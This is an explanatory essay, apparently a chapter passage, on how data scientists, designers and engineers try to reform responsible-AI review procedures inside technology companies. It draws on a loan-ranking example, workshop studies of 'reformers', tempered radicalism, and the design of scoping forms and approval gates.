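# How data scientists, designers and engineers try to reform ethical processes inside their own technology companies

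## How technology companies decide which projects go ahead

Technology companies decide what to build and release through meetings, forms and sign-offs. Most of these exist to control cost, quality and legal exposure. Some also address harm to a product's users or to other people affected by its output. An ethical process is a recurring procedure by which an organisation finds, judges and acts on possible harm from its products. It can be a full review with its own staff, or one question on a form that every team must complete. Companies usually group this work under "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products.

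Data scientists, designers and engineers who find their company's ethical processes missing or weak sometimes try to change them from the inside. The obstacles they face are easier to understand if one knows who works on a typical AI product and who can approve or reject it.

### The people involved

An AI product needs several kinds of practitioners, the people who build technology for a living. The product manager decides what the product should do and in what order the team builds it. Data scientists prepare the data, then train and test the model, which is the program that turns data into a prediction. Engineers turn the model into a service that runs reliably. Designers work out what users see and can do, often with researchers who interview and watch them. Executives control the budget, and lawyers, compliance officers and security specialists can usually delay a launch over problems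 in their own areas.

Ethics staff are employees whose assigned job is responsible AI, ethics or safety review. The occupation is young, and *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) noted that neither employers nor aspiring ethicists had a clear idea of what such a post was for. The study compiled a list of roles from job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviews with fourteen people who held such roles. A responsible AI manager, for example, guided the adoption of AI ethics principles across the company and needed to know AI law and policy.

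Large companies have since built whole structures around these posts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one headed by a council under the company's president and its chief technology officer, with vice presidents from every part of the business. "Champions" inside the product groups help their colleagues apply the company's internal standard, and a central Office of Responsible AI advises on the riskiest uses. Most companies have nothing so elaborate. In 2025, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders which function held primary responsibility for AI governance. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most common answer was information security, at 21%, followed by risk and compliance at 19%, dedicated AI governance roles at 17%, engineering at 8%, and internal audit or ethics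 at 5%. A further 5% named no function. The survey has no responses from China. A data scientist with a concern about fairness may therefore find that the department in charge deals mostly with data breaches.

Ethics staff are employed to raise ethical concerns, but a data scientist or designer who raises one usually does so in hours that a manager has assigned to other work.

### One project from idea to monitoring

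Suppose an online lender receives more loan applications than its staff can read. It wants a model that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, so that staff can start at the top of the list. The project passes through six stages: idea, scoping, approval, building, release and monitoring. In practice, teams skip stages, merge them and go back. Martinez and Viles (2022) surveyed 237 data science professionals for *A survey study of success factors in data science projects*, and only 25% said they followed any project methodology.

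The idea probably comes from the head of lending or a product manager, and the only record may be a line in a quarterly plan. The broadest objections are easiest to address at this stage, such as whether the lender should rank people at all or hire more people to read applications, and what happens to the applicants at the bottom of the list, whom nobody gets round to. But few practitioners hear of a project this early, and those who do may have nobody to raise these questions with.

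The next step is project scoping, in which the team defines the problem, data, users, measures of success and limits. The product manager and a senior data scientist usually settle these in a brief of a few pages. Their choices can create ethical problems before anyone writes code. For the loan model, they must first decide what counts as a good applicant. A borrower who pays late, with fees, may be about as profitable as one who always pays on time, so a model that predicts profit will rank the two differently from a model that predicts punctual repayment. The data are also incomplete, because the lender knows whether its past borrowers repaid but has no such record for the people it turned away. Any group it used to refuse too readily will therefore be underrepresented.

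US bank regulators give scoping similar weight. In their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies say that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, because the later choice of data, methods and tests depends on it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is advisory, so ignoring it does not by itself expose a bank to criticism from its supervisors.

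The project then reaches an approval gate, where a named person or body must agree before it may continue. For the loan model, the head of lending or a budget committee would normally approve the money and staff, and the decision would be recorded in minutes or on a signed form. The discussion is about cost and expected return unless somebody has put another subject on the agenda.

Some companies run an ethical review alongside the financial one. Microsoft first asks a team a few factual questions about its product, and the answers determine which requirements the team must meet. Certain uses go to a more thorough "Sensitive Uses" review, including any with "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". A model that ranks loan applications would very likely qualify. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the company handled more than 450 such cases, nearly a quarter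 of all those submitted since 2019, and reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features. A team that accurately describes its loan model as a tool for sorting a queue could face lighter requirements than a team that describes the same model as deciding who gets credit. Microsoft has added quality checks on how projects are assigned to each level of review.

These reviews take place before release, which can be long after the team has begun to build. While building, data scientists and engineers make hundreds of small decisions without a meeting. These decisions leave traces in code reviews, experiment logs and "tickets", the entries in a tracking system from which the team takes its daily work. Suppose a data scientist on the loan project notices that an applicant's postcode strongly affects the ranking, and that postcode is closely correlated with ethnicity in this lender's market.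 She can quietly remove postcode from the model, raise the issue with the product manager, or carry on. If there is no ticket for this kind of check, she has to take the time from work that does have one.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company where a workshop produced broad strategies, which the researchers then turned into concrete actions for each of fourteen governance requirements. They reviewed the results with the chief technology officer and agreed on a twelve-month plan, and the actions went into the company's ordinary ticket system alongside other development work. The method included getting management's agreement, so the practitioners were not acting alone.

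Before release, the heads of product and engineering typically meet with legal and compliance staff and go through a checklist. The concerns people can raise at this stage are fairly specific, such as whether the model misjudges one group of applicants more often than another, or whether staff can explain a low rank to the person who received it. A bank would generally validate a model before first using it, too. The Federal Reserve guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about change. Under the guidance, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. The guidance defines the risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences". A reviewer working strictly to that definition could pass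 a model that predicts repayment well overall but treats one neighbourhood badly, and leave that problem to whoever handles fair-lending law.

Companies can release a product in stages. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The lender could begin with one region, or have the model rank applicants for a month while staff kept reading applications in the old order.

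Several groups monitor a model after its release. Engineers watch dashboards for faults, a data scientist may compare predictions with repayments every few months, and customer service staff hear the complaints. Each group keeps its own records, so a pattern that shows up only when someone compares the complaints with the rankings can go unnoticed for a long time. People also find new uses for models. If the lender's pricing department starts to set interest rates by the ranking, it is using the model for something that no one scoped, tested or approved. This may happen in an afternoon, without a meeting, even though the Federal Reserve guidance treats such an extension as a source of additional risk that calls for fresh analysis.

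Writing down which check happens at which stage can expose gaps like these. LOTI's *Data & AI Ethics Capabilities Framework*, guidance for London's local councils, recommends that every organisation running data projects do this and make managers accountable for ensuring the checks take place. LOTI drew up a map of these checks for Brent Council.

### What researchers have found inside companies

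Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (August 2026), the fullest account of how this works in practice. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that studied people who build AI in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole group sorted the findings into themes.

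One theme is that responsible AI work has become more formal. In the earlier studies, it mostly meant individuals improvising. Many practitioners had never done fairness testing, which checks whether a system's results differ systematically between social groups. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal, or had a persistent colleague; developers in one study came across biases "by happenstance". From about 2023, Deng and colleagues find more and more accounts of in-house testing procedures, specialist posts, oversight committees and mandatory checklists. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. In 2019 the lender's data scientist would probably have had to invent her own test for the postcode problem, but at a large firm today she has a fair chance of finding a procedure for it. In the Stanford HAI report's survey, the share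 of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

The other theme, which Deng and colleagues found reported in more than 120 of the 161 papers, is that companies put responsible AI work behind the rest of AI development. People who test for bias often have to fit into the product team's timetable and manage only a superficial check. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Startups, with their survival at stake, tend to do worse than large companies. These reports run from 2019 through 2025, so they have continued even as procedures have spread.

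*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which combined interviews with a survey of product managers, found that principles, policies and committed leaders were associated with most responsible AI practices. For expensive practices, such as audits and bias testing, incentives were critical. This suggests that a company can adopt a policy in good faith and make many small improvements, yet still not run the tests that would delay a launch.

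Interviews are the main method in 106 of the papers in the review, and only two papers report controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what practitioners experience, but poor evidence of how any given procedure affects a product. The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it is weak evidence of what proportion of companies behave this way. The trend towards formality comes mostly from comparing different people in different years, and some of the later studies interviewed fairness specialists, who are the most likely to have a procedure to describe. In at least one exception, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

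The participants come mostly from the United States and Europe, and only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the American share as about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind under review. The search stopped in August 2025, and most of the papers concern older predictive systems like the loan model. The findings are only a reasonable first guess for companies that build chatbots and agents.

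### Why change the procedure

Suppose the lender's data scientist persuades her product manager to remove postcode from the ranking. This improves one product, but three months later another team builds a model for deciding which late payers to pursue first. Nobody on that team has heard of her objection, and their model uses the same tables, including postcode.

Timing also matters, because if she notices the problem a week before launch, fixing it could mean missing a date that executives have already announced. Deng and colleagues report that this work often fails because teams leave it until just before deployment or after it. They judge that it lasts better as part of the product reviews, model evaluations and launch gates that teams already go through. They base this judgement on a synthesis of many interview studies, since hardly anyone has tracked a procedure over the years to see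 whether it survives, but it fits the loan case well enough. A practitioner who tries to change the procedure, whom the following pages call a reformer, has a harder task than one who fixes a model, because she needs the agreement of people outside her own team. But if the scoping form had included a question about postcodes, the other team would have encountered it in its first week, whether or not she still worked there.

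## What makes a practitioner a reformer

A reformer is a practitioner who tries to change the organisation's procedures or structures, and not only colleagues' awareness or their own work. The data scientist who wants a postcode question on the lender's scoping form is a reformer. If she had only given a lunchtime talk on how postcodes stand in for ethnicity, she would have been an advocate, someone who tries to pass on an ethical concern to colleagues without necessarily changing any procedure. She would have been an operationaliser if she had only taken postcode out of her own model, because an operationaliser improves one small part of their own work for ethical reasons without changing the setting around it.

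All three names come from a single small study, *Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2024), published at CHI, a large academic conference on how people use computers. The researchers asked people to plan how they would deal with an ethical problem at work, then sorted them by what they were trying to change. The study covers would-be reformers' aims in some depth, but it can't show whether they achieved them because nobody followed up with the participants at work.

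### The workshops

The researchers ran six three-hour online workshops with a total of 26 people. Thirteen were practitioners working in industry as designers, user researchers, product managers, data scientists or engineers. The other thirteen were students, mostly training to be designers or product managers, who had interned or had other industry experience. Students and practitioners attended separately, in groups of three to six.

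Participants first wrote down ethical dilemmas from their own jobs. They chose one and put it on a "problem card", with blanks for what they would focus on, in what setting and role, what they wanted, and why. They then had ten minutes in a virtual shop of 73 "building blocks", each a piece of an existing ethics method. One method, Jet Gispen's "Ethical Contract", has a design team define its ethical themes, divide the responsibilities, agree on objectives and sign the result. The researchers split it into blocks so that a participant could take only the division of responsibilities. The 2024 paper gives the number of methods behind the blocks as seven, but an earlier draft of the same study, *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2022), gives it as eleven.

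Participants spent the next half hour assembling their blocks into a personal action plan, and could add colleagues, job titles and methods of their own. They then tried the plan on a different situation with a new partner, revised it and showed it to the group. Gray's research group, the UX Pedagogy and Practice Lab, has published a 40-card version that companies can run themselves. Its instructions describe an action plan as a personal set of guiding steps for acting in ethically complex situations. Even a plan to rebuild a company's whole approval process was therefore still one person's plan when the workshop ended.

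Six researchers reviewed the recordings and plans and judged each participant's stance. They started from categories in their own earlier work and acknowledge that their commitments as ethics researchers shaped their interpretation. Another team might have defined the roles differently.

### The participants and their plans

The clearest example of a reformer was a data scientist with eight years' experience, whom Gray and colleagues call Praveen. One of his dilemmas was that an employer tracked staff to measure their productivity. Another was that he had failed to find a balance between fair lending and a bank's profits. Senior managers had overridden his team's decisions without being open about why. His colleagues treated him as the resident expert on fairness, which he found uncomfortable.

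Praveen used his problem card to ask for an instant "stop project" criterion within project scoping, so that the company could halt a project when it discovered a potential harm. He also wanted projects to meet ethical release criteria, covering privacy and fairness, before launch. He wanted stakeholders to agree on a project's "no-go" conditions before work began.

His plan had three layers. In one, the people who approve projects, including the chief executive and clients, would have to consider the possible harm before giving approval. In another, his team would imagine damaging headlines about the product, agree on its ethical objectives, write them down and sign them. The third covered the side effects of using data and computing power, such as the environmental impact of training a model.

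The card calls for a rule that stops a project, while the plan, as Gray and colleagues describe it, consists largely of discussions and signatures. The plan does not specify who could halt a project that the chief executive wanted to continue, although one of Praveen's initial complaints was that managers overruled his team. Praveen himself doubted whether the plan was practical in a real workplace.

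A user experience (UX) researcher in another session, also a reformer, wanted people from different parts of the company to design together and rethink their principles. The researcher expected accountability for design decisions and the power dynamics of the business to be barriers. Praveen had faced both at once, since his managers could overrule his team and did not explain why when they did.

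Some participants changed roles during the three hours. One design student started as an advocate, wanting the team to care about being transparent with users. By the end, the student was working on who in the organisation should be responsible for what and how they should coordinate, which Gray and colleagues count as reform. A colleague who has heard a good argument for transparency may still assume it is somebody else's job, and a written division of duties makes that assumption harder to hold.

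Another student, "Sarah", moved in the opposite direction and finished as an advocate. During an internship as a UX designer, she had sat through meetings where the most dominant person did the talking, and she wanted to restructure them so that people could raise problems such as poor accessibility for disabled users. When she tested her plan on a company-wide meeting, she concluded much of it would fail, because people do not say what they think with "like 200 people on the call". She then narrowed the plan to conversations she had more control over.

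The software engineer, "Alex", had trouble thinking of an ethical dilemma. He eventually listed several, including pay discrepancies between colleagues and an unethical payroll program, but settled on bugs. He planned to sort the bugs and find who wrote and reviewed the code, then fix the bugs and share the lessons with the rest of the organisation. Gray and colleagues class him as an operationaliser because he said little about what led to the bugs or how they affected users. They warn that such narrow plans can give practitioners a false sense that somebody is dealing with the ethical issues.

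Alex is a borderline case. His three-step routine for handling bugs was clearly a procedure, and he wanted the whole organisation to learn from it. But he was not a reformer, because a reformer seeks an ethical process, one that deals with possible harm. His first step did record which groups a bug affected, but the consequences he talked about were upset clients and colleagues who had to repair his code. He would have been a reformer if he had proposed prioritising the bugs that hurt users most, which would have been a modest and probably achievable reform.

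Gray and colleagues define the reformer partly by state of mind, as someone who recognises that others in the organisation do not equally share their ethical vision and who wants substantial change in the organisation or the profession. A test based on what the person is trying to change is easier to apply, because a colleague can check it against the card or the proposal. This test also avoids an inconsistency in the paper, which mostly describes advocates as passing their awareness on to others but in one passage says that they focus on modifying their own practices.

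The same person can move between these roles. Praveen took on all three at different points in his plan, and Gray and colleagues report that reformers often moved back and forth between reform and advocacy. This makes sense because the lender's data scientist can hardly get a question added to the form without first convincing somebody that postcodes matter. "Reformer" therefore describes what a person is trying to do on a given occasion, not a personality type.

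### Refining, expanding and diverging

The researchers also tracked how the plans changed as people worked on them, and name three "process moves". In refining, the participant narrows a plan by picking a focus or dropping some parts, but keeps the same idea of what would count as success. Expanding adds people, topics or uses, and may change that idea. Diverging changes that idea, turning the plan towards a different goal that looks more achievable or fits better.

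Refining was the most common move, especially among practitioners, and reformers used it more than the other two groups did. Gray and colleagues think this is because reformers tried to work within what was already possible at their companies. The student who wanted clear responsibilities for transparency knew that the whole organisation needed them but planned a small procedural reform for the team alone, hoping that "ripples" would later become "waves".

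The same move can take someone out of reform, as it did with Sarah, or keep someone from ever reaching it. While choosing his building blocks, Alex widened his view to include how his code could affect users. But once he began to build the plan, he only refined it, and it remained a routine for finding and fixing faulty code. One UX designer began with a plan for team meetings and narrowed it to time spent working alone, reasoning that ethics is personal and that a group would only end up in "heated" discussions. The designer may be right about the discussions, but a plan for working alone does not change the team's decisions.

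Expanding has the opposite risk. The UX researcher who named accountability and power kept adding people to the plan, including designers, product managers and marketing staff. The researcher then added the organisation's own values to align them, and at the end wished for more time to add more. The additions were reasonable, since changing how departments work together requires those departments, but each new person also has to agree. Some participants saw so many connections between their own job and the rest of the industry that they got bogged down trying to fix everything.

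Diverging often began when someone discovered that something else had to come first. A student who wanted better protection for users' data decided that the plan would fail in an organisation where people did not yet see the need, and switched to raising awareness. A product manager working on an individual plan kept finding more steps, and decided to start instead with an internal session where colleagues would discuss a project's goals, ideas and technical limits. Gray and colleagues interpret this change as a move from individual action towards possible reform of the organisation.

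Praveen made all three moves. He narrowed each layer of his plan to particular people and decisions, but together the three layers expanded it. To test the plan, he diverged to another problem from his past work, whether a company may analyse sensitive staff records to improve diversity and inclusion. The plan suited the new problem fairly well. Instead of damaging headlines, his team would imagine damaging internal emails, such as one reporting that the analysis had leaked people's private information. He then refined the plan again to make each stage's goal more prominent.

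### Job role, experience and other limits

Years of experience did little to predict who would produce a reasonably scoped plan. According to Gray and colleagues, job role was a better predictor, and people in UX and product management found it easier to build a plan they could act on than people in more technical jobs. This may be because designers and product managers spend much of their week getting other departments to agree to things, and because the building blocks came largely from methods made for designers.

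The comparison includes only three technical participants, though, which is too few to show that engineers make poor reformers. The 2022 draft lists one data scientist, one data engineer and one software engineer among its 26 participants. The others all worked in UX or product management or were students with a background in them. One of the three technical participants was Praveen, whose plan was among the most ambitious that the researchers describe, and another was Alex. The study also could not have detected much about the effect of seniority, because the thirteen practitioners had 3.7 years of experience on average and none had more than ten.

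The participants also chose to attend. The researchers recruited through social media and their own professional contacts, and people who give three hours to an ethics workshop presumably already want to do something about ethics. The number of reformers at the workshop therefore doesn't show how many there are in a company.

Half of the participants were students, partly because the researchers wanted to see what support people would ask for if they did not have to consider the realities of long-term employment. In the 2022 draft, students took on the reformer role as often as practitioners did. This is what one would expect if carrying out a reform is dangerous but planning one is not.

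Many participants said the session helped them go from feeling hopeless to seeing tangible changes they could make. This is encouraging, but they reported it at the end of a workshop, and the study did not look at whether anyone used a plan at work. Gray and colleagues suggest that future versions run for weeks or months, so that participants have time to put their plans into practice and revise them. For now, the study supports the distinction between the three roles much better than it supports the workshop as a way to produce reform.

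### Refusal, protest, whistleblowing and orders from above

A practitioner is a reformer if they aim to improve their company's ethical procedures. Refusing a task, protesting or whistleblowing doesn't by itself make someone a reformer, because people also do these things for other reasons.

Suppose an engineer at the lender declines to build the feature that feeds postcodes into the ranking. Refusing to do work she thinks is wrong may be admirable, but it does not make her a reformer, because her manager can give the task to another engineer and the company will decide the next such case the same way. She would be a reformer if she asked for a rule that lets any engineer object to a feature on ethical grounds and requires the manager to answer the objection in writing before reassigning the work.

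The same distinction applies to strikes. Employees who stop work until the lender drops a contract with an aggressive debt collector want one decision reversed, while those who strike for a review board with the power to reject such contracts want a new procedure. The second group are reformers who have chosen to protest. They could have made the same demand in a polite memo, but a strike makes it more expensive for the company to refuse.

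A whistleblower passes information about wrongdoing to someone who may act on it, often a regulator or a journalist. The aim is usually to expose and stop a particular harm. If the data scientist sends a regulator evidence that the loan ranking discriminates, the regulator may order the lender to fix the model, or even to change how it approves models, but the regulator has then made the reform. She counts as a reformer only if she is also trying to change her employer's procedures. Once she has resigned, she is campaigning from outside the company. Many real cases will be mixed, because the person who calls the regulator may well have spent a year asking for a proper review without getting one.

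The ethics officer whose job is to write procedures is harder to classify. When she writes a scoping form as part of her job, the change is management's, and she does not build the product, so in the strict sense she is not a practitioner. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of people employed in AI ethics, found that they had little formal structure behind them and had to rely on personal influence and charisma in companies that put the product and its performance figures first. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs", each pushing an agenda through the organisation without much support and often at high personal risk. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) describes industry professionals more generally, who may push for change because of their own values, their official role or both, while pursuing careers in organisations that may not welcome it.

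An ethics officer who campaigns for a power she lacks, such as a veto over launches, is acting as a reformer, whatever her job title. Studies of ethics staff are therefore useful evidence about reformers, although ethics staff, unlike other reformers, can raise ethics during working hours without an excuse.

The last case is a manager who imposes a review. A head of data science who orders her own team to check every model for unfair results before release has changed a procedure, perhaps for the better, but this is ordinary management because she needed nobody's agreement. If she also wants the product and sales departments to delay a launch when a model fails the check, she has to persuade them or find someone senior who will, because they do not report to her. She is then in much the same position as the data scientist with the postcode question. A manager in the middle of a large company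 may well be in both situations in the same week.

### Tempered radicals

Management scholars Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described a similar figure long before the workshops, in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). Their "tempered radicals" are loyal to their organisation but also committed to a cause, a group or a set of beliefs that differs deeply from the organisation's prevailing culture and may conflict with it. Their later summary for CGO Insights, *Tempered Radicalism*, explains that "tempered" suggests moderation, but also having a temper, and the tempering of metal, which becomes stronger through heating and cooling.

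Later research on climate activism and AI also uses the idea of tempered radicals. Schifeling (2025), in *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions*, counts them among the employees who bring the concerns of outside social movements into their companies. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* applies the term to responsible AI practitioners. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) calls tempered radicalism a natural approach to advancing responsible AI, because tempered radicals prefer change from below to waiting for company leaders or governments.

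In *The Tempered Radicals*, Meyerson (2004) gives the example of Barbara Waugh, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory. In the late 1990s Waugh was organising a conference on environmental sustainability when the company cancelled all conferences to save money. As Meyerson tells it, a conformist would have given up, and a radical might have protested loudly or leaked something unflattering to the press. Waugh noticed that some of her speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the event a "customer visit" and, though prepared to lose her job over it, held it in September 1998 with 150 people.

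Many tempered radicals are reformers too. David Welton (a pseudonym), a trainee on a Swiss bank's leadership programme, wanted the bank to audit its own social and environmental conduct. He spent a year winning over his fellow trainees, and the executives then approved the idea and appointed him to co-lead a task force to begin the audit. He fits the definition of a reformer in every way except that he did not build technology.

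But a tempered radical need not want a new procedure. Meyerson includes a department manager who insisted on taking the Jewish holidays off, which was unusual in his office. Over the years his colleagues copied him as they were promoted, and eventually the company adopted a personnel policy that made such observances easier. He helped change the procedure, though Meyerson doesn't report that he ever asked for it. Under the stricter definition, the reformer was whoever proposed the policy, and the manager was just living by his own values at work.

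A reformer doesn't need to be a radical. An engineer can fully share her company's culture, believe its published AI principles, and still think that the release checklist has a gap. As more companies adopt responsible AI policies, such reformers should become more common, because they can present their proposals as something the company has already promised to do. Reformers may also be less tempered than Meyerson's subjects, as employees who strike for a review board would be.

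The two ideas also differ in scale. Much of what tempered radicals do is small and personal, and Meyerson argues that small steps can add up in ways that are hard to predict. But she finds that people do better acting together than alone when the target is big and specific, such as a significant shift in company policy. Changing a company-wide approval process is such a target, so the lone data scientist, though a natural example, is probably not the best model of a successful reformer.

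Meyerson's evidence is broader than that of the workshops. She and Scully began with 30 interviews, and in 1995 she interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as agents of change. Her evidence also includes accounts of what happened afterwards, which the workshops lack. However, her published cases are mostly successes, and much of the information about them came from the people at their centre, so they cannot show how often tempered radicals fail.

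The older work describes how reformers can stop pushing for change, which the Gray study's three-hour workshop could not have picked up. Meyerson and Scully observe that belonging to an organisation while disagreeing with it is uncomfortable, and that people tend to escape the discomfort by leaving or assimilating. CGO Insights adds that people who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use that position to lobby for change. The data scientist might resign before the lender changes its scoping form, or she might stay, be promoted, and come to find the old form adequate.

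## Project scoping and approval

When a lender's team decides whether its model should predict which applicants will pay on time or which will be profitable, it is choosing a target variable, the quantity the model will predict. This choice largely determines which applicants rank highest, though few people would regard it as an ethical decision.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such choice in detail. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

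### How a car-loan project changed its target

A DataVector subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but his colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at a person's salary, while others thought a lead was good if the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

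The plan failed because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team chose credit scores as a substitute. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's explicit consent. But it had approximate score ranges for about 10% of its leads, and the business team wondered whether a model could predict the ranges for everyone else. Analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, so the task became predicting whether each person's score was above or below 500.

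This did not work either. Too many people had a recorded range of 476 to 525, which straddles the cut-off, and at best the models did slightly better than chance. The data scientist added free tax data on incomes and house affordability by US ZIP code, but this did not help. The company would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the project.

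The two versions of the task treat borrowers differently. Matching gives most people some chance, since there may be a dealer somewhere who lends to people like them, but it reproduces any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Under the cut-off, someone with a score of 480 might never reach a dealer, even one who used to lend to such people, but dealers might also see borrowers they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or correcting the dealers' biases.

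The team never explicitly debated this, and moved from one version to the other because it lacked data. Two other questions seem just as important. If the law stops a company from looking up a person's credit score without consent, should the company have a model guess it? And who was looking after the borrowers, given that the dealers were the customers and the company measured success by whether they stayed?

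CarCorp is a single case, and the project never produced a working model, so no one was denied a loan because of the cut-off. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in other DataVector projects and chose this one because the work of defining the problem was especially visible. The case is good evidence of how an ethical choice can go unnoticed, but not of how often this happens.

It may happen less often now. Deng and colleagues, whose review includes the DataVector study, cite five papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that many teams consider fairness earlier and more systematically. While still defining the problem, these teams look for bias in the training data and try to anticipate harm to marginalised groups. Barocas co-wrote both the original study and the review, so he is in effect updating his own finding.

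There is reason for caution, because practitioners interviewed about fairness have some incentive to say that their teams think about it early, and because looking for bias in the data is narrower than questioning the target. CarCorp's team could have checked every sensitive attribute in its records and still switched from matching to a cut-off without discussing what the switch meant for borrowers. Deng and colleagues also report that companies in regulated fields such as finance, hiring and healthcare often formally require fairness testing but rarely assign anyone with the expertise to do it.

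### What a better scoping document would include

Passi and Barocas describe three ways a target variable can lead to unfair results, drawing on earlier work by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Teams can turn all three into scoping questions.

The quality that a model predicts may be unevenly distributed between groups. For example, an employer hiring salespeople might define "good" ones as those with the highest predicted sales, which may favour one group over another. Sometimes a different target would serve the business equally well with a smaller disparity, but the employer has to compare alternatives to find it.

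The records may also be less accurate for some groups. For example, police departments use arrests as a stand-in for crime, although arrests are a racially biased measure of who commits it. A model trained on arrests learns this bias. The usual tests will not reveal it because the test data contain the same errors, so the model can score very well even when it is wrong about crime.

Finally, the target may be harder to predict from the available data for some groups than for others. The lender probably knows less about recent immigrants, who have short credit histories, so its model would make more mistakes about them.

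These questions assume that the team should build something. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested asking whether a low-tech or non-technical approach would work equally well, whether the technology might do more harm than the problem it addresses, and whether it solves a version of the problem that a computer can handle instead of the actual problem. CarCorp would have had trouble with the last question, because it wanted to know which dealer would lend to a person but ended up trying to predict whether the person's credit score was above or below 500.

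The *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, is a fuller attempt to structure this early conversation. It is a set of questions to help people decide whether to go ahead with a proposed AI system, and under what conditions. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and models, and how the organisation would govern it. The researchers designed the guidebook with leaders, AI developers and frontline workers at US public agencies, and with community advocates.

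A private company would need to adapt the guidebook. A child welfare agency can at least ask whether a tool serves families, since that is the agency's job, whereas a product manager at the lender has a revenue target. Because the guidebook was designed with its likely users, there is good reason to expect that people will be able to use it, but this doesn't show that it has led an agency to turn down a bad project.

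A scoping form for the loan model that drew on all this work might include the following questions:

- What would staff do if the lender did not build the model, and how bad would that be?
- What exactly will the model predict, what is that standing in for, and which alternatives did the team reject?
- For which applicants are the records less accurate, or the predictions likely to be worse?
- Will the model infer anything that the lender may not lawfully ask for or look up?
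- Who will be affected without being a customer, and has anyone spoken to them?
- What would count as success for the applicants, as well as for the lender?

The team should also have to reopen the form when its answers change. If CarCorp had used such a form, the team would presumably have completed it at the start, when the plan was to match people with dealers. Everyone could have signed it in good faith, and it would have been out of date a few weeks later. In a passage that Passi and Barocas quote, Barocas and three other researchers observed that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly, and rarely revisit them critically. It would help to have a simple rule that sends a project back to whoever approved it when the target variable, the data source or the intended users change. The lender could put this rule in its ticket system, where a data scientist would see it on the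 day she changed the target.

### Five features of an approval gate

Two companies can both require someone to read a form and decide whether to approve a project, yet get very different results. Most of the difference comes from five features of the review: what triggers it, who conducts it, what evidence the reviewers see, whether they can reject a project, and who can overrule them.

What triggers an ethics review matters because reviewers cannot refuse a project they never hear about. A company can review every project, which is slow, or only those that meet certain criteria. With the second approach, a loan model may not be reviewed if its team describes it as a way of sorting a queue.

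Who the reviewers are determines which problems they are likely to notice. A budget committee will spot an optimistic forecast, but it may take a fair-lending lawyer or someone from customer service to see that applicants at the bottom of the list will never get an answer. It also matters whether the reviewers' bonuses depend on the launch.

Reviewers who see only the team's slides are largely judging the team's presentation. They can judge the project better if they see the form, the rejected targets and some results for different groups of applicants, and if they can send the team back for more evidence.

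The remaining two features determine whether reviewers at the gate can only advise or can also veto a project. The product's managers may ignore advice, but a veto stops the project unless someone with the authority overrules it.

Under advisory review, teams may talk more openly because the reviewers cannot block their projects, and they may come earlier, when changes are easier to make. Advisory review is also much easier for a reformer to obtain, since no manager has to give up power. But a company may ignore advice that would be expensive to follow. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could only advise. In 2022 they voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive announced the drones anyway. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and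 Axon paused the project. The resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote, but members who resign cannot use the same pressure on a later project.

If reviewers can veto projects, teams have a reason to describe their work in ways that avoid review. Reviewers may also hesitate to veto a product that the chief executive likes, and the veto has little force if a vice president can easily reverse it.

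In an intermediate arrangement, reviewers advise, and any manager who rejects their advice must sign a written explanation. This adds little work for the company when the manager has good reasons. For the lender's data scientist, it is probably a more realistic request than a veto. A new trigger for review is more realistic still, and she could ask that any model using postcode go to a lawyer before the team builds it.

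### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

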